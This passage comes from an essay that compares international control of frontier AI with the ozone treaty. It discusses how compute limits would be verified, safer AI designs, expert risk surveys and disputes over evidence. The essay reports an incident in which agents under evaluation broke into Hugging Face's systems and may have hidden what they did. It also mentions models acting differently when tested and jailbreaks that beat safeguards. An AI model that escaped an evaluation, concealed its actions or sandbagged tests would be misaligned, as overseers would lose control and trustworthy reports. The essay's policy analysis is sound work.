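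It is encouraging that the two reports agree, but they are not fully independent, since Miles Brundage worked on both and Aaron Scher, who led the draft treaty on superintelligence, co-wrote the Oxford report. The five-year figure is also a forecast about engineering that nobody has yet tested at scale. Scientists were already measuring CFCs in the air before governments negotiated the ozone treaty, but governments would have to create much of this condition for AI themselves, and start spending on it well before they had an agreement to verify.

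### What the traces do not show

Inspectors can learn very little about what a building's chips are computing from its size and power supply. The pattern of power use may show whether the chips are training a model or running one, but not whether the training is permitted. Inspectors would therefore also need the network taps and repeated calculations, and even these leave a margin of error. For example, 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed for 30 days would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP. If inspectors could account for this to within 5 per cent, as much as 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could go undetected, which is five times what the draft treaty would allow in a single run. The same error would matter much less if the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP.

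Copied weights leave hardly any physical trace. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run it on a few chips, far below the scale that Baker and colleagues aim to monitor. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when used on a small scale. Network taps and security features might help keep a model inside a monitored site, but inspectors could do little once someone had taken a copy off-site.

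Power meters wouldn't detect a more efficient training method either. Inspectors with access to the code might notice one, but those who only had to confirm a FLOP count would have no reason to look for it.

### A check that needs nobody's consent

The most important difference between the two cases is that CFCs leave a record in the air, which all countries share. Scientists could measure CFC-11 from Shandong with instruments in Hawaii, without the Chinese government's permission. The gas stays in the air for decades, so scientists who miss an increase one year can still find it later. They would have noticed the increase whichever country it came from, even one that had never joined the treaty, although they might not have known who was responsible.

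AI has no equivalent. Analysts can use satellite images without consent and go back to old ones, but the images mostly show what a site could do rather than what it did. Sensors inside a data centre can show what it did, but only if the government lets inspectors install them. After a secret training run ends, the building looks the same as before. The nearest substitute anyone has proposed is secure chips that keep a lasting log of their own work, but this would cover only the chips inside the system, and a non-party could keep all of its chips outside it.

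Defenders of AI verification can reply that inspectors would often see a large new site before anyone used it, whereas scientists could detect CFC-11 only after it had escaped. The largest data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), and satellites can detect land being cleared. If a government set out to build a huge new data centre, inspectors would therefore have a better check than the ozone treaty provides.

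But the warning can be as short as four months when there is no land to clear. xAI made its first Colossus data centre by filling a disused appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 graphics processors, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10 Hyperscale Data Centre Companies*. More importantly, a government that wanted to break an agreement might not need to build anything. The United States already has dozens of large AI data centres, and China has some too. A new satellite image of a known site would not reveal a forbidden training run inside it.

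How much satellites can help depends partly on how large a site has to be before it matters. Epoch AI has trouble finding data centres below about 100 MW. A 100 MW site with chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2 would hold about 118,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, these could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six hours and 10²⁶ in about 25 days. Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit on the largest sites, but enforcing a limit near the current legal thresholds would depend mainly on tracking chips and getting inspectors inside.

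## Whether dangerous AI has safe substitutes

Governments find it easier to keep a limit, and inspectors have less cheating to look for, when people can get what they want another way. In 1987, CFCs had substitutes for some uses but not yet for others. It is unclear whether a safe substitute for the most capable AI models can exist.

### What could replace CFCs in 1987

Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, describe the search from the inside, having worked on the phase-out themselves. The position differed a great deal from one use to the next:

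| Use | Position in 1987 | What took over |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Cheap alternatives had been on sale since the 1970s | Hydrocarbon propellants, pumps, sticks and roll-ons |
| Foam food packaging | HCFC-22 was in production, but US regulators approved it for this use only in 1988 | HCFC-22, then hydrocarbons |
| Cleaning electronics | Companies were still looking for a replacement solvent | Water-based cleaners, and soldering that needs no cleaning |
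| Refrigeration and air conditioning | HFC-134a looked promising, but nobody sold it | HCFCs and HFCs |
| Fire protection (halons) | No single replacement | Water sprinklers for most electronics, and an end to releasing halon in tests and training |

CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans. The alternatives cost so much less that Mexico's spray-can industry switched to them with its government's support. European companies denied that alternatives existed while selling CFC-free sprays in the United States. As a result, cosmetic and convenience sprays still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, weighted by damage to the ozone layer. Governments could therefore promise a large cut before anyone had worked out how to replace the chemicals where that was harder.

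Electronics companies found a substitute for the cleaning solvent CFC-113 faster than DuPont expected. DuPont wanted to sell them a new solvent, but the Los Angeles Times reported in 1988 that one promising candidate was highly toxic to laboratory animals. In January of that year, AT&T had announced a water-based process that cleaned just as well as CFC-113. Solomon said on Your Undivided Attention that lemon juice and water did pretty well for simple electronics.

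Refrigeration took longer because producers expected safety tests on HFC-134a to last at least five years. Before regulators had approved it, car makers jointly announced that they would use it, which gave chemical companies the confidence to invest. DuPont sold its first HFC refrigerants in 1991 and was making eight blends by the end of 1994, according to ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*.

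Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15 per cent of the former uses switched to HFCs or other fluorinated chemicals. In the other 85 per cent, people switched to a different technology, stopped the chemicals from escaping, or did without the product. Most buyers wanted a result, such as dry underarms or clean circuit boards, and did not care whether a CFC was involved.

### Temporary substitutes

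The replacements for CFCs in refrigeration came from a small change to the molecule, in which hydrogen takes the place of chlorine:

CFC-12: CCl₂F₂
HCFC-22: CHClF₂
HFC-32: CH₂F₂

Most of an HCFC breaks down in the lower atmosphere before it can reach the ozone layer, because its molecules contain hydrogen. HFCs contain no chlorine, so they can't release any in the ozone layer even if they reach it.

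HCFCs still did some damage, so environmental groups wanted to ban many of them almost as soon as they became important. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future CFC demand with HCFCs. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the company argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in HCFCs and keep customers on CFCs for longer. DuPont had an obvious interest in saying so, but the problem was real, because companies hesitate to build factories for products that governments plan to ban. In 1990 the US Congress restricted HCFCs anyway and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22. The treaty's members added HCFCs to the treaty's list of controlled substances in 1992 and sped up the phase-out in 2007.

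HFCs solved the ozone problem but added to global warming. By 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, mostly because they were replacing CFCs and HCFCs, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing from the Ozone Secretariat. Without controls, yearly emissions would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The Kigali Amendment requires most industrialised countries to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, and developing countries to cut them by 80 or 85 per cent in the 2040s. It allows some HFC use to continue, partly because some uses still have no good replacement. Ten countries with very hot climates got later deadlines because some alternatives work less well there.

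World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By August 2026 the amendment had 174 ratifications, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). Funding may fall short. The treaty's technology panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the November talks. Governments agreed on $695 million, a little over half of the lower figure.

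### Whether regulation created the substitutes

People who want to regulate AI often say that safer designs will appear once companies have to find them. DuPont's search for alternatives to CFCs gives this some support. The search began in the mid-1970s, when Americans were turning against spray cans, and stopped in about 1981, after a new administration hostile to regulation took office and scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss. In September 1986 DuPont said that it had identified alternatives for some uses by 1980, but that neither the market nor government policy had given it a reason to commercialise them. It thought that, with the right incentives, companies could supply them in volume in about five years.

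Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the claim on the whole industry by tracking 14 possible CFC substitutes through American patents and scientific journals and comparing them with industrial air pollutants unrelated to ozone. After 1987, patents mentioning the substitutes rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500 per cent. A second method, which compared the substitutes with a weighted mix of the other chemicals, gave smaller increases of 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles. The earlier bans on spray cans had produced no such rise.

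Patents climbed gradually after the treaty, and the rise became statistically clear only in 1989. They should have jumped at once if companies had finished the work in secret and were waiting for the treaty before they filed. Consumer pressure does not explain the rise either, because patents rose about as much for chemicals that never went into consumer goods. The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of the threat of stricter American regulation, which Maxwell and Briscoe think also motivated DuPont.

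Dugoua concludes that a modest but binding first agreement made research worthwhile, and that this research lowered the expected cost of further cuts, which allowed governments to agree to a full ban. The scarcity of CFCs may also have helped pay for the research. The US Environmental Protection Agency projected that American producers would gain about $7 billion in profits as the treaty restricted supply, and DuPont said it would spend most of its higher CFC profits on alternatives, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

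Regulation probably turned the CFC substitutes into products that people could buy, but chemists had known of HCFCs and HFCs since the 1930s. They also knew that a good refrigerant would have to resemble a CFC with less chlorine. Manufacturers still had to do a lot of work to learn how toxic each candidate was, make it cheaply and redesign the equipment, but they knew roughly what they were looking for.

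### When the harm can be separated from the use

A safe substitute is possible only if designers can keep the useful function and remove the harmful property. CFC-12 was useful because it boiled at a convenient temperature and did not burn or poison people. It was harmful because it carried chlorine to the stratosphere. Designers never fully separated the two, because the molecule's stability made it safe to use but also let it reach the stratosphere intact. The HFCs that replaced it are still stable enough to warm the climate, so companies are now moving to HFOs, a related family that breaks down much faster. Whether a substitute counts as safe depends on which harm people are trying to avoid.

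Some dangerous AI capabilities would be easier to do without than others. Detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous is a tiny part of what a model learns, and few customers need it. Pursuing a goal over many steps without supervision is much closer to what customers pay for, though plenty of useful work, such as answering questions, does not require it. Skill at finding flaws in software cannot be separated into safe and dangerous parts, because companies need the same skill to repair their programs that criminals need to break into them.

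If the feared danger is general capability itself, meaning a system's ability to plan, persuade and do research better than any person, then no redesign can remove the danger without also removing the ability that buyers want.

Many alignment researchers would object that capability is harmful only when it serves bad goals. On this view, the substitute for a dangerous superintelligence is an equally capable one that reliably pursues good goals. Such a system would be ideal and may be possible, but nobody can yet show that a highly capable model has good goals, and a model that obeys its owner does not protect others from a malicious owner. In 1980, chemists could name their candidate molecules and measure the chlorine in them, but there is no comparable way to measure a model's goals.

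### Proposed safer kinds of AI

Narrow tools are the most familiar candidate for a safe substitute. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the US non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, later expanded) that the worst danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and that a system with only one or two of these would be much easier to control. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, also wants developers to build narrow tools. The standard example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence better than any human but can do nothing else.

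Buyers who switched to narrow tools would lose flexibility. Developers can build a narrow tool where they have plenty of data and a clear measure of success, but a company can't order one for every odd office task. Biologists have gladly adopted AlphaFold, but someone who uses one general model to write code, read contracts and plan a trip would see separate tools as a poor substitute. Narrow tools can also be dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had set a drug-design program to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it and generated 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX.

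*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would keep the generality of advanced AI but remove its agency. One part would generate possible explanations of the data and estimate how likely each is to be true. The other would use those explanations to answer questions, giving a probability where they disagree. The system would have no goals of its own, so if asked whether a drug will work, it would estimate the chances but not try to arrange a trial. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high.

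A Scientist AI would not carry out tasks, which is what businesses increasingly want from AI. Good answers and honest probabilities might satisfy researchers and doctors, but not a company that wants software written and tested overnight. Users could also easily turn a Scientist AI back into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal, having an ordinary program carry it out, reporting the result and asking again. Refrigerator owners, by contrast, cannot turn HFC-134a back into a CFC. Using a Scientist AI as a guardrail would let businesses keep their agents, but it would then be a safety device for the dangerous product, not a substitute. The 2025 paper is also a research plan, without a full-scale system to test.

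Among possible safe substitutes, models trained without hazardous knowledge have the best experimental evidence. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models did about as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the filtering held up far better than earlier safeguards had. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further.

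Most buyers would hardly miss the filtered information, and governments could license unfiltered versions to the virologists who would. Filtering is the closest thing AI has to a replacement refrigerant, but it deals with only one harm. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, so a search tool might undo much of the benefit. They were also small by frontier standards, and a much more capable model might work out the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering also would not stop a model from learning a dangerous skill from harmless text.

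A more ambitious idea is to build systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Under Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's plan, as Lennart Finke describes it in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, developers would extract the algorithms a trained model has learned, rewrite them as ordinary code, and attach a proof that the code meets stated safety requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general form of the approach, which needs a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will produce only those outcomes or bounds the chance that it won't.

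Better automated theorem-proving makes it easier to prove a system safe, but someone still has to describe the world accurately and write down what counts as harm. This is feasible for a chip or a railway signal, and engineers in such fields already pay for formal proofs. It is very hard for a general assistant that gives advice to strangers, so buyers who switched to provably safe systems would lose general use. Finke observes that many people in AI development treat provably safe systems as intractable.

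The last candidate is existing models, which need no further research. People could keep using them while a cap like the one in the Scher draft prevented stronger ones. Buyers already accept these models and would lose only the improvements they had expected. But they resemble HCFCs more than a safe substitute. They still have the harmful property, though perhaps to a degree that governments would tolerate for now, and people keep finding ways to get more out of them. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 to malicious actors. Such counts depend mostly on what gets reported, but they show that a cap at today's level would not remove the harm.

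### Whether buyers would accept less

The usual objection to all of these designs is that people prefer capable agents. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that connecting a system to the internet and giving it more compute makes it both more useful and more dangerous, so the unsafe version wins in open competition.

One reply is that buyers preferred CFCs too. DuPont's customers resisted the alternatives while they could still get CFCs, which were cheaper, and changed their minds when they saw that the rules would end the supply. One electronics manager told Maxwell and Briscoe that the end was clearly coming and that companies would rather move at their own pace. AI buyers who could no longer get a forbidden agent would presumably also settle for the best legal product.

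No government has yet taken a popular AI agent off the market, so any forecast of how its buyers would react is uncertain. The ozone case is an imperfect guide because the refrigerant was a very small part of what people were buying. CFCs cost about $1.50 a kilogram, according to Andersen and colleagues. If a car's air conditioner held one kilogram, a refrigerant five times as expensive would add $6 to the price of the car and cool the driver just as well. With AI, capability is most of what the customer pays for, so a less capable substitute is a worse product. When users of ozone-depleting chemicals faced a real loss, they fought the restrictions, as the farmers who won exemptions for methyl bromide did.

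The reply therefore works best where a safer system does the same job, as a filtered model does for nearly everyone. It also depends on how governments write the rule. The ozone treaty weighted chemicals by how much they damaged ozone, which rewarded any company that moved to a less damaging one. A plain compute cap applies equally to safe and dangerous designs, so it gives developers no particular reason to look for safer ones. Aguirre's proposal is closer to the ozone treaty because it would impose the heaviest legal liability for systems that combine intelligence, generality and autonomy, and lighter liability for those that don't.

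### Why a pause needs conditions for ending

A phase-out with good substitutes can be permanent. Once refrigerators ran on other chemicals, hardly anyone wanted CFCs back, and governments never had to say when they would allow them again. Finke surveyed a range of arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, and found none that specifies the conditions under which it would lapse altogether.

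Without safe substitutes, people would continue to want the AI that a limit forbade, perhaps more each year, and governments would keep asking how long they had to wait. Some advocates, including Aguirre, answer that certain levels of AI should never be built. Most proposals expect the limit to end eventually, so they need what Finke calls a relaxation condition, an agreed test that must be met before the limit rises.

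A good test for lifting limits on AI would measure the real danger and have a result that all sides could verify, but these aims conflict. Everyone can verify that five years have passed, but that wouldn't show that AI was safe, and developers could spend the time preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might reject its verdict. A long period without AI incidents would be weak evidence that stronger models were safe, and anyone who wanted the limits to continue could stage an incident.

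Another option is to keep the limit until developers demonstrate a safe substitute. Finke suggests that governments could raise it once developers had built provably safe systems that delivered a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted ones. A less demanding test would require only that a capable model produce no harmful output under determined attack. In one trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected model, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. Several people did so within five days when the developer opened the challenge to the public. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the limit too soon.

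Because nobody can yet write a satisfactory test, Finke recommends starting the restrictions at once and working out the conditions later. The Vienna Convention put research before restrictions, which was tolerable because ozone loss was slow. Finke's agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any member could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

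This is a sensible way to begin while the answer is unknown, but any government that wants the limits to lapse could refuse every proposed condition and extension. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could decide instead. That would make obstruction harder, though a government left out of the subset would have less reason to join.

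## Scientific agreement about the harm

Governments would have to agree that advanced AI was dangerous before they limited it, and that it had become safe enough before they lifted the limit. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before the science was settled. The general chemistry was well established, but scientists had not yet agreed on what caused the ozone hole.

### What scientists knew when governments signed

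Laboratory work supported the chlorine reactions that Molina and Rowland had described, and NOAA's chronology lists international assessments from 1981 and 1985 that governments could draw on. But nobody expected half the ozone over Antarctica to disappear every spring. The theory had predicted a small, slow loss, which Solomon recalled on Your Undivided Attention as about 5 per cent in a hundred years.

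Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs for the ozone hole. Others thought that ozone-poor air was rising from below, or that strong solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone. If either of these last two explanations had been right, cutting CFCs would have done little about the hole. The three explanations implied different things about the air inside the hole, so in August 1987 more than 100 scientists travelled to the far south to measure it from aircraft, balloons and the ground (*Ozone Depletion at the Poles*, Physics Today, 1988).

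The expedition's scientists were still at work when diplomats signed the treaty on 16 September. Using aircraft, they found chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions shown earlier, far above its normal level in the places where ozone was disappearing. The expedition ended in October, and by the following summer the full data had removed any real doubt that people had caused the hole.

The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists set up by NASA and other agencies in 1986, reported in March 1988 that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the Antarctic ozone loss, although the cold, isolated air over the pole created the conditions for it. The panel also found losses above places where people live. From 1969 to 1986, ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north fell by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent on average over the year, and by 2.3 to 6.2 per cent in winter. The winter losses were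 about three times what the models had predicted. The panel said only that CFCs and other gases might explain all or part of the northern decline.

Earlier that March, DuPont's chairman had refused a request from three US senators that the company stop making CFCs. The company reversed its position three weeks later, after the panel's announcement, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*.

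Agreement about a harm has at least four parts, and ozone scientists did not reach all of them together:

| Part | September 1987 | June 1990, when the parties agreed to a phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: how the product does harm | Strong for chlorine in general, disputed for the hole | Strong for both |
| Size of the harm | Weak, since the models had missed the hole | Moderate, with measured losses in the north as well |
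| Measurement that tracks the harm | Strong over Antarctica, disputed elsewhere | Strong |
| Remedy | Strong on the direction, disputed on how far to cut | Strong |

The freeze and the 50 per cent cut of 1987 therefore required a credible mechanism, a measured loss of ozone, and a remedy that would clearly help if the mechanism was right, but not agreement on the size of the harm or the cause of the ozone hole. The Conversation's *The ozone hole is both an environmental success story* notes that President Reagan backed the talks while many uncertainties remained and the chemical industry was eagerly exploiting them.

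Governments agreed to a full phase-out only after scientists had confirmed the cause of ozone loss. By then, better substitutes and the promise of a fund were also pushing governments toward it, so the science was only part of the reason. Still, a total ban probably needs firmer scientific agreement than a partial cut, because governments are giving up more.

### How AI would do the harm

AI could cause a catastrophe if criminals or governments used a capable model to attack computer systems or design weapons, or if people lost control of the AI itself. The risk of misuse is fairly easy to agree on, but scientists disagree much more about whether people could lose control.

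In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, to assess such questions. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio explains that people could lose control of an AI system if it has a goal they did not intend, is capable enough to pursue it, and runs somewhere that gives it the chance. The panel found that all three conditions were met in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

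The panel gave two readings of this incident. The default reading is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

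AI researchers have seen each part of the mechanism at work outside the laboratory, so it is more than a hypothesis. But ozone chemists could calculate roughly how much ozone a given amount of chlorine would destroy. Their estimates were off by a factor of three in the northern winter and by much more over Antarctica, but they had an equation they could correct. No one has an equation for calculating the chance that a model escapes control from how it was trained. The mechanism of harm from AI is probably somewhat less well understood than the mechanism of ozone loss was in 1985.

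Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a different criticism of the panel's first report, published in July. The report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build and train the models, although the report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The ozone treaty's drafters didn't have to decide whether to blame the chemicals or manufacturers such as DuPont, because cutting CFCs dealt with both. With AI, people who blame the technology may want a cap on it, while those who blame the companies may prefer liability and consumer law.

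### How large experts think the harm could be

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* takes a similar view, warning that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on and that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. Agreement that the evidence is poor is useful, but negotiators can't use it to estimate the damage.

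*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025, on 24 kinds of AI risk. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers, a procedure known as the Delphi method. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took new precautions. The average estimate was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5 per cent (95 per cent interval 16.9 to 26.4) for dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 16.6 per cent for competitive races between developers. With practical precautions in place, the average was still above 10 per cent for five risks and at least 5 per cent for all 24.

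These alarming five-year estimates used a broad definition of "catastrophe", which included any event causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American agencies use when they weigh safety rules, a million deaths would amount to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. One expert could have been imagining a terrible pandemic and another an expensive cyberattack. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and they describe the results as expert belief, not measured frequencies. Experts willing to spend three rounds rating AI risks may also worry about them more than most of their colleagues do.

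The best-known older figures come from Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8 to 51.4 per cent of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. When one version of the question asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, so some must have given much higher estimates.

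Such results can vary greatly with who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a close variant of that question. Their median answer was already around 50 per cent before the event began.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is probably the most useful result for a treaty, since it concerns what governments should do. But a researcher could want to slow down because of a 2 per cent risk or a 60 per cent one, so the result is weak evidence of whether researchers agree on the size of the harm.

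Individual experts disagree at least as much. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who in one statement suggests 10 per cent over 20 years as a reasonable figure to give governments and in another puts the risk above 50 per cent. At the low end, forecasters in a tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite put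 the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent.

The ozone models were also badly wrong about the size of the ozone loss, but instruments showed how large the error was. No measurement so far can show whether 3 per cent or 50 per cent is the better estimate for AI.

### Why one number settled arguments about ozone

Scientists express the thickness of the ozone layer as a single number, in Dobson units. The thickness has a true value, so different instruments measuring it at the same place and time should give the same result. It is also closely tied to the harm, because less ozone overhead means more ultraviolet light on the ground.

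This allowed scientists to settle disputes. In 1985, satellite data seemed to show that the world had lost about 1 per cent of its ozone each year since late 1978, or some 7 per cent in total. Ground instruments showed a smaller loss. The Ozone Trends Panel traced the difference to the satellite instrument's diffuser plate, which was degrading in orbit at a rate that earlier analysts had misjudged. The panel corrected the satellite readings by comparing them with ground readings taken at nearly the same place and time, which reduced the estimated loss to 2 or 3 per cent. The sun had also grown less active over those years, which should have caused a loss of between 0.7 and 2 per cent by itself. On the corrected satellite figures alone, the human share could have been anything from zero to 2.3 percentage points.

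The most alarming global figure for ozone loss was wrong, and scientists who wanted action helped correct it. I think the correction did more for the treaty's credibility than a frightening number would have, because anyone who doubted the corrected figure could check it.

AI evaluations have no equivalent of the Dobson unit, the standard measure of ozone in the atmosphere. A score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, is easy to reproduce but may be a poor measure of harm. In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks without help but could not get a usable result, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that this may be more common than the company believes, and that dangerous abilities may change suddenly as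 models grow.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed that report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason for reassurance will cease to apply as models improve. The reviewers considered the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised the review as affirming the conclusion but questioning the method.

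In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In November, METR investigated in more depth how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

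Outside access of this kind is a real advance, but a sceptical government could not repeat the analysis, whereas any country could buy a Dobson instrument and take its own ozone measurements. Measurement of AI is far behind where measurement of ozone was in 1987, and better access would close only part of the gap while researchers disagree about what to measure.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

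The most developed dissent is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did. They think it will change society over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

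Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and more observations gave astronomers the answer. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold.

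In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an AI system that took its instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would immediately be sent back for redesign. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem and say AI can help detect it. They also reject basing policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to derive such estimates.

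The criticism of the estimates is largely right, and the spread of expert answers supports it. The criticism of benchmarks is also strong. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but that was very little evidence that it could practise law. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in use.

The argument about early failures looks weaker after the Hugging Face incident. The agents did misbehave before anyone gave them great responsibility, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but they did it by breaking out of the test that was supposed to catch such behaviour. Defenders of the essay can point to the panel's default reading, that ordinary security would have stopped the agents. Bensinger and colleagues, who wrote independently of the essay, give another reason for doubt. Within a year, AI went from never beating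 the best Go professionals to never losing to them, and a similar jump in more general abilities would leave little time for trust to build gradually.

Calling a risk speculative also doesn't settle whether to act on it. In September 1987, the claim that CFCs caused the ozone hole was speculative in this sense, because it was either true or false and measurements would soon show which. Governments signed the Protocol anyway, although they kept the first cuts modest. But scientists were already flying aircraft to take those measurements. AI researchers have no comparable expedition, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think expert consensus is unlikely because the two camps start from such different views of the world.

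Disagreement about the remedy may be a bigger obstacle to a treaty than disagreement about the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limits on who can obtain powerful AI. They think such limits would be nearly impossible to enforce and would concentrate power in a few hands, which they fear more than a runaway system. They would rather make society resilient, partly by spreading AI widely among defenders. People worried about superintelligence think that spreading it widely could start the catastrophe. Nobody in 1987 seriously argued that cutting CFCs would make ozone loss worse. The two camps do support some of the same measures on AI, including incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks, so a treaty limited to those measures would need much less scientific agreement than a cap.

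Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have tried to work around the lack of scientific consensus by reversing the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and signed by Hinton and Bengio among others, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Under such a rule, continued disagreement would keep the ban in place. But governments would first have to adopt the rule, and those that doubt the danger have little reason to do so.

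### Whether the public feels the danger

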